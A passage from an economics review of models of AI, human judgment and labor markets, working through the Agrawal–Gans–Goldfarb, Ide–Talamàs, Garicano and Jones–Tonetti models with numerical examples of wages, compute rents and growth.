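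Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence separates these abilities. Their best evidence is an experiment in which university debaters received an AI tool. Weaker debaters became clearer, and stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing implementation skill and complementing judgment. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure implementation skill or judgment separately.

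The paper also compares a person using a tool with a fully automated system, whose judgment it sets equal to the person's multiplied by a number ρ no greater than 1. It argues that an automated system can't adapt as a person does, because someone has to specify its judgment before the work begins. Small handicaps compound, so if the designer has γ = 0.9 and ρ is also 0.9, the machine has γ = 0.81 and makes about 4.3 improvements instead of nine. Each improvement would have to be worth 2.1 times as much for the machine to break even.

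From this they conclude, paradoxically, that better cognitive tools make full automation less attractive. The conclusion depends on the tools improving while the automated system stays the same. That assumption might fit a drafting program and a factory robot, but it is hard to accept when the same AI model can be both a designer's assistant and an autonomous agent.

The replacement test amounts to letting ρ rise above 1. A machine that spots an improvement 95% of the time makes 19 improvements, over twice as many as the human designer, so compounding, which had protected the designer, now favors the machine. The need to specify judgment in advance limits a program with fixed rules, but it is a weaker argument about an agent that tries a design, looks at the result and changes its plan, even though the agent was trained beforehand.

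Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* extends the idea of a cognitive tool to transformative AI, "assuming it remains under human control". This condition isn't enough to preserve the complementarity between AI and human judgment, because an AI could obey its owner perfectly and still be better than the owner at finding things to improve.

### Geniuses and the questions they receive

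In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb no longer assume that AI only predicts. They ask how AI like the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, would affect other knowledge workers.

Questions lie along a line, and the answer to one of them is known. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and their work loses value steadily with a question's distance d from it, reaching zero at a distance q. Geniuses work out an exact answer to any question, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. The net values are

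- routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero beyond q
- human genius: 1 − ηd²
- AI genius: 1 − η_AI d²

where η and η_AI measure how costly new knowledge is for each. With q = 0.4, η = 1 and η_AI = 2, this gives:

| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

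Before AI, geniuses are scarce, and a manager sends them where they add the most compared with routine workers. With these numbers, they add the most at a distance of 0.4, where routine workers become useless but a genius's costs are still moderate. Then AI geniuses become available in unlimited supply. At first the organization leaves routine workers where they are, assigns AI to the intermediate questions, and moves human geniuses to the farthest ones, where they outperform AI the most. Once the manager reconsiders everyone's work, AI replaces the routine workers too.

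The abstract says that this may happen "if AI efficiency approaches human genius efficiency", but the model requires much less. AI displaces all routine workers whenever η_AI is at most 1/q². In the example that is 6.25, so AI could face over six times a human genius's costs and still take all the routine work. Since the model also requires q to be below one half, the threshold is always above 4, and any AI good enough to be worth using on every question clears it. (The model includes neither wages nor a separate price for compute, and expensive compute could delay the displacement.)

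Questions in this model arrive at random, each equally likely, and a correct answer to any of them has the same value before costs. The manager only assigns them to workers, knowing exactly how far each question lies from the known answer and what every worker can do. Agrawal and colleagues say that a triage system could fill this role, and software could easily compute the ranking they derive as the rule for assigning questions. No one checks the answers, since geniuses are always right. The model therefore can't show whether people would keep the job of deciding what is worth asking, and the human geniuses at the frontier are answering hard questions rather than overseeing anything.

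People stay at the frontier because the model assumes that η_AI is at least as large as η. If η_AI falls to 0.5, AI's answers are worth 0.875 at the farthest point, compared with 0.75 for the human genius's, and AI is better at every distance above zero. With AI in unlimited supply, the manager then has no reason to send any question to a person. Human work at the frontier fails the replacement test as soon as AI is slightly better than the best people. Garicano, in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), a comment on the paper, adds that pay also depends on whether AI can work without any human action and on whether valuable problems run out before compute does.

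### What people want and what serves it

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016), an early account of the framework, illustrates judgment with a doctor who suggests a treatment based on the patient's age, lifestyle and family, then offers to discuss how the patient feels about the risks. "Judgment" here covers both the patient's preferences and the doctor's work in finding a treatment that suits them. This makes it easy to confuse the claim that only people can say what people want with the claim that only people can work out how to get it.

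The case for letting people say what they want is very strong. A patient who would rather have one more year of work than three years of rest isn't making an error that more data could correct. In the interview with Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb argued that however capable machines become, AI meant to help people would still depend on them to know what they want. People's wants also conflict, and predicting them perfectly would not determine whose should prevail. In *Book review*, which discusses Gans's textbook on the economics of AI, Kasy (2026) gives the example of social media algorithms that maximize advertising revenue while possibly harming democracy and mental health. He sees the problem as whose objectives the algorithms pursue.

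This claim passes the replacement test almost by definition, but it supports few jobs, since nobody pays patients for having preferences. An AI could infer many of those preferences from what the patient has said and done, and ask about the rest. In the models, the doctor earns the wage for judgment, so a forecast of lasting wages depends on people being better than AI at working out what serves the patient's preferences.

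There is a serious case that some decisions will need human judgment for a long time. Goldfarb described an executive at a large healthcare organization who hears from at least twenty sellers of AI tools a week and chooses one or two. The executive knows which decisions the staff want to keep, who has the power to resist a change, and who would be miserable but unable to resist. Little of this is probably written down, it changes as people come and go, and the organization may need years to discover that a choice was wrong. Goldfarb thinks an AI could do this in principle but that "we're a long way away" from it. Such estimates call for caution, since he also admitted that in 2018 he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

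Some writers think AI has already made judgment plentiful. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) contends that AI now produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost, leaving verification and legitimacy scarce. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) replies in effect that only an imitation of judgment has become cheap, because the output carries no verification. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that such accounts use "judgment" in different senses. If an AI ranks 500 grant proposals in an hour, the ranking's appearance doesn't show whether the AI has worked out which projects would serve the funder's aims.

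AI agents already do part of this work, however. The podcast's hosts asked Goldfarb about a system that sees a crowd with umbrellas and concludes that it is raining, when the crowd is actually a protest. Goldfarb called the mistake a failure of prediction. In his view, judgment is deciding whether avoiding such mistakes is worth the trouble. Fradkin answered that a reasoning model could look up the forecast or read the news, and so perhaps has that judgment already. A coding agent makes the same kind of choice when it decides to run another test before handing over its work. It weighs the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong, usually without asking the person it is working for.

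Goldfarb answered that even a very good model makes mistakes, so someone must decide how to act if it is right 99.99% of the time and whether to act differently at 99.9999%. That decision depends on what people value, and they may well want to keep making it themselves, but a hospital can make it once for a million diagnoses.

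## Models of firms where AI can or cannot work alone

Firms ration the time of their most knowledgeable people. For example, a junior lawyer drafts a contract and consults a partner only when a clause is too difficult. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, and they have used it to study how workers at both levels are affected when AI can do the drafting, the advising or both. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) presents the main model, whose results depend heavily on whether the AI can take on a job without a person.

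### How a knowledge hierarchy works

Each person has some amount of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. A worker spends one unit of time on one problem and produces one unit of output if they solve it. A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver, someone more knowledgeable. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver turns out not to know the answer either. Since a worker with knowledge z gets stuck on 1 − z of their problems, a solver has time for

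n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 1/2, a solver can support two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half of their problems alone. Knowledgeable workers are valuable partly because they interrupt less, and the best solvers end up with the best workers. IESE Business School, where both economists work, gives the example of a law firm, in which better associates tend to work with better partners.

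Suppose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the paper's illustrations, and h is 1/2. Without AI, everyone with knowledge below about 0.76 is a worker and everyone above it is a solver. A person who can solve every problem earns 1.58. A person who can solve none still earns 0.36, because they can take on a problem and bring it to a solver.

The solver's job is only one part of oversight. Solvers don't choose which problems the firm takes on, and Ide and Talamàs state that their model doesn't explain where these problems come from. Solvers also don't check finished work, because workers in the model always know when they have failed.

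### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

In the model, AI turns compute into agents. Every agent has the same knowledge, z_AI, and uses one unit of compute. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with the same knowledge could. It can take on problems alone, work under a human solver, or act as the solver for human workers. A non-autonomous agent can only advise a person who is stuck. Ide and Talamàs give Klarna, a payments company that automated over 700 customer-service roles, as an example of autonomous AI, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as an example of non-autonomous AI.

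They assume that there is more compute than people can work with, but also more problems than people and compute together can attempt. Some autonomous agents therefore always work alone, and the rent on a unit of compute equals what such an agent produces, z_AI. Nobody becomes unemployed, because even a person who knows less than the AI can take on a problem that would otherwise go unattempted.

The table shows the model's results when AI can solve 85% of problems. It assumes three units of compute per person, an invented figure that affects only the last two rows.

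| | No AI | AI can work alone | AI can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of a person who can solve nothing | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay of a person who knows as much as the AI | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pay of a person who can solve everything | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Income of compute owners, per person | 0 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Output per person | 0.69 | 3.26 | 0.87 |

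With autonomous AI, the most and least knowledgeable people gain. The most knowledgeable supervise AI agents, and the least knowledgeable get a good adviser at a moderate price. People with knowledge between about 0.63 and 0.95 lose because the AI competes with them as a solver. If the AI can only advise, an agent can't earn anything without a person to advise, and there are more agents than people need, so the rental price of compute falls to zero. Anyone can then reach 0.85 with free help, which benefits people who often get stuck the most. The best solvers lose because workers have a free alternative to them.

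Letting AI work alone can't reduce output in this model, because an autonomous agent can do everything an adviser can, and competition leads to the highest output that the available people and compute allow. In the example, autonomy raises output a great deal because most of the compute would produce nothing if it couldn't work alone.

In this example, forbidding AI to work alone would raise average pay by about a fifth but cut output by almost three quarters. Balsinde points out in *Introducing AI Agents*, a summary of a talk by Talamàs, that the loss falls on owners of compute. If those owners live mostly in rich countries, the trade-off is also between countries. A government could instead let AI work alone and tax the income from compute, which could leave everyone better off in this example. But the model doesn't include a government, and it doesn't address whether a real one would share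 the income.

The effect on the least knowledgeable workers depends on how good the AI is. With a more basic autonomous AI that solves only 42.5% of problems, their pay falls from 0.36 to 0.27. This AI isn't good enough to advise anyone, so it works as a cheap subordinate and takes up the time of the best solvers. People with knowledge as low as 0.53 become solvers, and the least knowledgeable workers get worse help. In this example, AI has to solve about 71% of problems before the least knowledgeable workers gain from it.

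Ide and Talamàs use the distinction to interpret the experiments in which weaker customer-support workers and writers gained most from AI. The AI in those experiments advised people, so the same pattern may not hold for agents that do the work themselves. They also cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, job postings for office work that requires little knowledge fell while those for executives rose, as their model predicts for a basic AI worker. This is only weak support for the model, because postings change for many other reasons.

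### What the best solver is paid for

When AI can work alone, a solver who helps AI agents earns

w(z) = n(z_AI)(z − z_AI)

With h at 1/2 and AI knowledge at 0.85, n is 1/(0.5 × 0.15), or 13.33 agents. By themselves these agents would solve 11.33 of their 13.33 problems. A person who can solve everything brings the total to 13.33 and earns the difference, which is 2. A person with knowledge 0.97 earns 13.33 × 0.12, or 1.6. (The formula applies only to people above about 0.95 in this example. Those between 0.85 and 0.95 help human workers instead.)

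A person who can solve every problem earns the same however good the AI is, as long as the AI still fails at some problems.

| AI's knowledge | Problems it cannot solve | Agents per solver | Pay of the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425 | 57.5% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 13.3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1 | none | – | 1 |

A better AI asks for help less often, so each solver can support more agents while receiving the same number of requests in total. The solver always spends the whole day on problems that only they can solve, at two problems per unit of time. When AI knowledge reaches 1, no such problems remain. Ide and Talamàs find that the AI then advises every human, a person with knowledge z earns 1 − h(1 − z), and the most knowledgeable people earn 1, which is less than they earned before AI existed.

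This sudden drop at the end could give experts false comfort, because pay is safe until AI is perfect only for someone who can solve every problem. The person with knowledge 0.97 earns 1.39 without AI and 1.6 when the AI's knowledge is 0.85, but only 0.97 once the AI reaches 0.97. The share of people who know more than the AI also shrinks, from 15% when its knowledge is 0.85 to 0.1% at 0.999, when each of them needs 2,000 agents to stay busy.

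No AI agent can take the solver's job in this model, because all agents know the same things, so one can't help another. Ide and Talamàs defend this by arguing that firms will rent whichever model is best, though they show in an appendix that weaker models can coexist with it if they need much less compute. A firm could then have a cheap model try each problem first and pass the ones it can't solve to an expensive model. To apply the replacement test, suppose a second model can solve everything but needs twice as much compute as the first. Firms would combine 13.33 cheap agents with one expensive agent, and the best human's pay would fall from 2 to about 1.74, the cost of the compute that replaces them. If the second model needed more than 2.35 times as much compute as the first, firms would still prefer the human.

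Because the model ranks all knowledge on a single scale, someone who knows less than the AI can never help it. In practice, an office assistant who knows that a client hates phone calls might help an AI that is better at everything else. People might therefore keep some of the solver's work for longer than the model implies, though an AI agent that could ask the client would need less of this help.

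### Mistakes the AI does not notice

Real AI systems often give wrong answers with no sign that they are wrong. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such errors to the hierarchy. The AI's mistakes look correct to anyone who doesn't know the subject, and a person has to spend time validating its answers. When AI takes over the workers' tasks, firms therefore hire fewer junior people but want them to know more. As AI improves, the number of workers per expert falls at first and rises only later.

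They explicitly state the assumption behind this result, that "human oversight remains essential regardless of deployment configuration". Their model sets the rate of hidden mistakes separately from the AI's capability, so an AI that can attempt more problems doesn't automatically need less validation. But the model assumes that only people can validate. If a second AI could find the mistakes at some finite cost, firms would compare that cost with a junior employee's wage, and the demand for more knowledgeable juniors could disappear.

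Xu and colleagues cite evidence that early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. That fits their model, but it also fits a model with a basic autonomous AI that never makes hidden mistakes, so we can't tell from it whether senior people keep their jobs because they check the AI's work.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks how large a manager's team can become. AI reduces the time each worker takes from the manager, but some decisions still need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If these decisions take at least a fraction f of the manager's time per worker, the team cannot exceed 1/f workers. For example, if f is 1%, the limit is 100 workers. Without such a minimum, the team can grow indefinitely.

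Farach writes that the floors are "imposed, not measured", and sees a way around some of them. A decision needs careful judgment when a firm can't cheaply try the alternatives before committing. A newspaper can't both publish a story and withhold it, but a software firm can have agents build two versions of a page and compare them. Where AI makes such trials cheap, it replaces the manager's judgment with computation, and the floor falls. (For Ide and Talamàs's solvers, a similar saving would lower h. If each request took a quarter of a unit of time instead of half, the best human would earn 4 instead of 2, as long as the AI still had problems it couldn't solve.)

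### Garicano's three regimes

All of this assumes that there are always more problems to work on. Garicano drops that assumption and asks what becomes scarce when compute is plentiful. He uses the term "opportunity" for a problem that someone can assign to a worker or an AI, and he gives opportunities a price. The model then has three regimes, which differ in who receives the income.

| | Who works | Who receives the income | Price of compute | Price of an opportunity |
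|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce relative to opportunities | Everyone | Workers, solvers and compute owners | z_AI | 0 |
| Compute is plentiful and AI is autonomous | Only people who know more than the AI | Owners of opportunities, and the remaining solvers | 0 | z_AI |
| Compute is plentiful but every job needs a person | Everyone | Workers and solvers | 0 | 0 |

Ide and Talamàs assumed the first regime when they compared workers and solvers with and without autonomous AI. Garicano compares compute in this regime to fuel and says that people earn money by saving compute. A worker who solves a problem without asking the AI leaves the AI free to work on another one.

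In the second regime, some compute is unused, so its price is zero, and a person who knows less than the AI can't save anything of value. Firms give every problem to the AI first. People who know more than the AI still earn n(z_AI)(z − z_AI), so with AI at 0.85, the most knowledgeable person earns 2 and someone at 0.90 earns 0.67. Everyone below 0.85 loses their work.

Who gains the income that workers lose depends on who owns the scarce opportunities. Ide and Talamàs derive this regime in their appendix and treat the customers who have the problems as the owners. Firms compete for these customers, so a firm that uses only AI has to leave them the whole value of the solution, while one with the best human solver can keep 15% of it. Under this assumption, the lost income reaches the public as nearly free legal advice or accounting. But if a few companies control access to customers, they could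 keep the income. The equations allow either outcome, and the difference would matter greatly to workers who have lost wages.

In the third regime, everyone works, compute is free, and all income goes to labor. Pay becomes more equal because a knowledgeable person adds little to a very capable free adviser. In the example with AI at 0.85, pay ranges from 0.85 to 1.24, compared with 0.36 to 1.58 before AI. Garicano places today's radiology in this regime, since varied cases and legal liability keep a person involved in each case.

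He allows the required human contribution to be judgment, accountability or a physical act. These take very different amounts of time, and the conclusion that labor receives everything depends on human time running out before compute does. Human time runs out first in Ide and Talamàs's version because a person spends a whole unit of time on every problem. If the law required only a signature that took a thousandth of that time, one person could sign for 1,000 jobs. An economy with three units of compute per person would then run out of compute long before people ran out of time to sign, and compute owners would again receive much of the income, even though every job still required a person.

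### The packaging cost

Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new opportunities at a cost C each. He calls this the "packaging cost" of turning a messy real-world need into a task that an AI can attempt. Since an AI solves the task with probability z_AI, firms create more opportunities as long as C is below z_AI, and they continue until compute is scarce again. Compute then rents for

r = z_AI − C

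When the AI's knowledge level is 0.85 and the cost of creating a new opportunity, C, is 0.25, compute rents for 0.60 and wages stay positive. If C is 0.85 or more, nobody creates new opportunities, and people who know less than the AI remain without work. Garicano concludes that this outcome requires three conditions at once: autonomous AI, more compute than opportunities, and a high cost of creating new ones.

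Wages can be positive and still be lower than before AI. A person who cannot solve any problems earns r(1 − h) here, which is 0.30 when C is 0.25. Before AI they earned 0.36, assuming there were enough opportunities for everyone. Their pay would fall unless C were below about 0.14, a much stricter condition than Garicano's.

He lists four parts of packaging: specifying the job, supplying the AI with suitable data, checking the result, and protecting customers enough that they can safely pay for it. The first is direction and the last two are largely accountability, so three of the four are oversight. The proposition treats the combined cost of all four as a fixed number without specifying who does the work.

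If only people can package jobs, the packaging cost C can't stay fixed. Suppose that one person can package ten jobs in a unit of time. The economy then has at most ten jobs per person, however much compute it builds. Once there is more compute than those jobs can use, firms compete for packagers, whose pay can rise to 8.5, or ten jobs at 0.85 each. C rises with their pay until it reaches 0.85, and compute becomes worthless. This is the regime in which every job needs a person, because a person has to package it. Garicano's proposition requires new opportunities to keep up with compute, which can happen only if packaging expands without using more human time.

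AI could make that possible. Suppose it does the packaging, and packaging a job takes four times as much compute as attempting it. Each job then uses five units of compute and produces 0.85, so a unit of compute rents for 0.17 and C is 0.68. If the rent fell below 0.17, packaging would become cheaper, firms would create more opportunities, and the rent would recover. C stays below z_AI however inefficient the AI is at packaging, so the economy never has a lasting surplus of compute.

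Machine packaging therefore prevents the collapse, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. With compute at 0.17, the person who can solve nothing earns 0.085, less than a quarter of their pay before AI. As AI gets better at packaging, their pay rises, passing the old level once packaging a job takes less than about a fifth as much compute as doing it. So in Garicano's model, the least knowledgeable workers benefit when AI becomes good at overseeing AI. The packagers lose, because their high pay depended on being the only ones who could package jobs.

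Some designs already assign parts of packaging to machines. *The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (2026) proposes separate AI agents for analyzing requirements, writing tests and reviewing code, with a supervisor agent to coordinate them, but it doesn't measure how well the agents do the work. Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, keep people at both ends of their sandwich to set the aims and take responsibility for the result. A customer still has to want something, but an AI could turn that want into a specification by asking questions. Making the result safe to pay for is harder to hand over completely to AI, because a customer who suffers a loss needs a person or company to sue.

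Cheap packaging also can't create opportunities that nobody values. Garicano points to vast unmet needs in personalized education, continuous medical care, infrastructure and science, and these needs may remain vast for a long time. But his model gives every solved problem the same value, however many the economy has already solved. A family probably values its first hour of free tutoring in a week far more than its fortieth, so an AI that could package the fortieth hour for almost nothing would add little to anyone's income.

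## Growth models limited by the tasks people still do

Garicano's packagers can cap an economy's output no matter how much compute it builds. Growth economists have studied this kind of cap for years, though they rarely describe the people who cause it as overseers. In their models, people keep doing some essential tasks for a time or forever, and growth depends on how fast machines take over the others.

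Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* presents the most fully developed of these models. Its parameter for the share of tasks that people never lose barely affects its forecasts for the next few decades, even though an assumption of lasting human oversight would seem to belong there. The forecasts depend much more on how fast machines took over work in the past.

### From bottlenecks to weak links

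Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones and Tonetti describe it, people and machines each have a fixed productivity at every task, and the economists choose how fast tasks pass to machines. The tasks people still do can limit growth. But if AI takes over all the work of making goods and finding new ideas, growth can explode, accelerating until income becomes infinite at a definite date.

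Automation has two opposing effects in this kind of model. If machines take over 10 of the 50 tasks that people do, the same workers can concentrate on the remaining 40 and do more of each. That helps a great deal when every task is essential. But firms also have to spread their existing machines over 10 more tasks, so they need more or better machines to benefit fully.

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) added machines that improve over time. Better machines make the output of automated tasks abundant, which lowers capital's share of income, while automating more tasks raises it. If the two effects balance, an economy can keep automating for generations with steady growth and a stable capital share, much as the American economy has done.

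Jones and Tonetti prefer the term "weak links" to "bottlenecks". That term goes back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. Conversable Economist recounts that the model was named after the rubber O-rings that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In slides from February 2026, Jones includes quality control, a form of checking, among the tasks whose failure can greatly harm a firm.

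### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

If AI made some tasks so cheap that the economy could have unlimited amounts of them, and nothing else changed, the gain in output would depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) and on those tasks' current share of all costs (s).

The calculation is easiest with σ at 0.5, where the model works like a series of steps that each take time. If a step takes 2% of the total time and becomes instant, the whole process takes 98% as long, and output per hour rises by a factor of 1/0.98. For other values of σ below 1, the model's production function is

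Y^(−k) = A + B, with k = (1 − σ)/σ

where A stands for the tasks that AI makes unlimited and B for the rest. Because the exponent is negative, A shrinks as more of its tasks get done. Under competition, A's share of the sum equals those tasks' share of costs, s. When their output becomes unlimited, A falls to zero and only 1 − s of the original sum remains. Solving for Y shows that output grows by a factor of

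(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for one third of GDP, or half of labor's two-thirds share. The table gives the percentage gain in output.

| Work that becomes unlimited | Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
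| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, with a larger share | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate the gain from cognitive work at 18% with their preferred σ of 0.3, slightly below what the formula yields. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives cognitive work as 50% of inputs and the gain as 19%. Those figures fit a σ of 0.2.

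These gains are small partly because the formula keeps the amount of all other work fixed, so everyone who loses a cognitive job stays idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, twice as many people would do that work, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining so many people would take a long time, so 19% may be closer to the truth at first.

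### The pace of automation since 1950

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines have taken over tasks, but no statistical agency records this. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

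They then worked out how fast machines and people must have improved to match recorded productivity growth. Machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital received 35% of income on average, so this gap contributed about 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which averaged 1.2%. Everything else, including people's improvement, contributed about −0.1 points.

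In this accounting, replacing workers with a machine doesn't immediately raise productivity, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the workers would not have improved much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

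These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people would fall to 0.1 points. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

### Tasks that people never lose

The second half of the paper uses these findings to simulate the future. In the simulation, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

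The model specifies how good machines are at each task compared with people. The history of automation provides evidence about this for tasks that machines have already taken over, but not for the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore try values of 3%, 0 and −3% for the share of tasks that firms never automate.

If the share is 3%, machines have no ability in the last tasks, however good they become at others. If it is 0, machines are useless only at the very last task, so people always have something to do, but their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. A share of −3% stands for a world where machines have some ability at every task and firms automate everything once wages are high enough. This case makes the same assumption as the replacement test, but applies it to all human work at once.

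They also use two speeds of improvement. In one, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they do in the computer industry.

| Long-run result | 3% of tasks stay with people | People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero | Machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
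| Workers' share of income | 100% | a little over 60% | 0% |
| Growth per person, historical pace | falls to 0.5% a year | rises toward 19% a year | explodes |
| Growth per person, computer-industry pace | falls to 0.5% a year | explodes around 2060 | explodes around 2060 |

The 0.5% is the rate at which people themselves get better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection, reasoning that today's college graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

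The three paths look almost the same until long after the present. In simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, at the historical pace, annual growth rises from 2.0% to about 3.0% around 2080, and income per person in 2060 is only 15% above its old trend. According to Jones and Tonetti, the paths at this pace are indistinguishable for 75 years. The explosion, where there is one, takes about two centuries to arrive, according to Balsinde's talk summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

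If machines improve at the computer industry's pace, growth in the May simulations is 4.7% in 2020, 7.3% by 2030 and 13.0% by 2040. The March version of the paper has income becoming infinite around 2060. Growth is faster in the May simulations, which imply a somewhat earlier date. These calendar dates deserve little weight, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice the long-run American rate, and the Federal Reserve economists mentioned earlier found that AI had barely affected productivity so far. It is more useful to place the explosion roughly forty years after all machines begin to improve like computers.

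A rough calculation shows that the share of permanent human tasks matters little at first. People did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks each year, that share will take about 90 years to fall to 3%. At 4% a year, roughly the computer industry's rate, it will take about 46 years. Whether firms can go below 3% makes hardly any difference until they approach that level.

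Jones and Tonetti use three values for the share of tasks that people will keep, "chosen to illustrate different possibilities" rather than estimated. All three fit the past equally well, so data on output so far can't distinguish between them. Someone can therefore accept their forecast for 2060 at the historical pace and still be sure that AI will eventually replace every overseer, but not if they expect this within ten years, because replacement that fast would break the historical pattern that the forecast extends.

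### Deciding which matrix to invert

Jones and Tonetti expect some work to stay with people for decades, but little of it is oversight of machines. Besides the dementia care, rewiring and business negotiations mentioned earlier, they name running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. Negotiating a deal involves some choice of goals, but most of their examples are care or manual work.

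Oversight does enter the historical data. The instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to treat factory management as an important category of tasks, and they define an automated task as one performed "without human involvement". If ChatGPT followed this definition strictly, it would count a welding robot with a technician watching it as only partly automated. It is hard to know how strictly ChatGPT applied the definition in its estimates.

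The instructions also require every task to have existed in 1950, so overseeing AI can't appear as a new task, and a firm's AI reviewers have to fall under an older one, such as inspection or management. Jones and Tonetti explain that new tasks fit badly into a model with weak links because each additional essential task can hold output back. In Acemoglu's framework, a new task for people raises wages and output, but in this model, if AI created a new need for careful checking, output could fall.

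In his essay, Jones gives oversight a larger role by leaving people to choose which hypothesis to test as well as which matrix to invert. He offers these decisions as examples of weak links today, and he also asks what would happen if machines could do everything a person can. Suppose AI learns to make these decisions but robots remain poor at physical work.

The gain formula gives a first answer. Suppose a tenth of cognitive work consists of deciding what to do, so that deciding accounts for 3.3% of all costs (an invented figure). With σ at 0.3 and no one changing jobs, the results are:

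| Work that becomes unlimited | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| Cognitive work except deciding | 1.17 times |
| All cognitive work | 1.19 times |
| Everything except deciding | 4.3 times |
| Everything | no limit |

Automating decisions adds about 2% to output while physical work is still scarce. If making decisions were the only work left for people, automating it would remove the last limit on output. So the economic value of an AI that can direct work depends mostly on whether robots can do physical jobs such as wiring buildings and caring for patients. A forecaster who expects robots to lag therefore has little reason to worry about who directs the software.

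If AI did all cognitive work, the economy could still grow for a while by moving people into physical jobs and building more machines. But output would reach only about 3.2 times today's level, even if the tasks machines do today could also be done in unlimited amounts and every office worker did physical work as well as the people already doing it. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at physical work.

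Pay would change more than output. Jones argues that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. In his example, automating 75% of radiologists' tasks can raise their pay because they do more than read scans, whereas a self-driving car does all of an Uber driver's tasks, so drivers' pay falls. By the same reasoning, a research director whose only remaining task is choosing hypotheses could earn more until AI can choose them too. The director's pay would then fall, while electricians and nurses would go on earning more.

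This answer probably understates the importance of deciding in research. Jones and Tonetti measure research in units of general output, so a shortage of carers slows the discovery of ideas in the same proportion as everything else. But a mathematics department doesn't need more carers to prove more theorems. If AI could choose and test hypotheses alone, ideas that need only computation could arrive much faster even while physical work remained scarce. Studying that case requires a model in which research is automated separately from the rest of the economy.

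The model also assumes that a machine that takes over a task always does it properly. Jones notes in the essay that in a chain of weak links, damage to one link can do great harm. His example is a criminal using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. A bank might reasonably keep human checks that slow its daily work because they could prevent a disaster, but a model that measures only output would count only the slowdown.

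### Evidence for a σ below 1

All the slow forecasts rely on a low σ. The estimates described at the start, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, measure how easily capital replaces labor in general. Jones and Tonetti regard them as upper limits for σ between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks machines already do and give them tasks people used to do. The estimates can include both responses, while σ between tasks covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in the March version. A later draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their forecast.

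The most direct evidence is the fall in computers' share of income since 2000, described at the start. Computers took over more tasks in those years, which by itself should have raised their share. The data date from 2024, so they hardly reflect recent spending on AI, but the longer history supports the same conclusion. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone in 1970, knowing how cheap computing would become, would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

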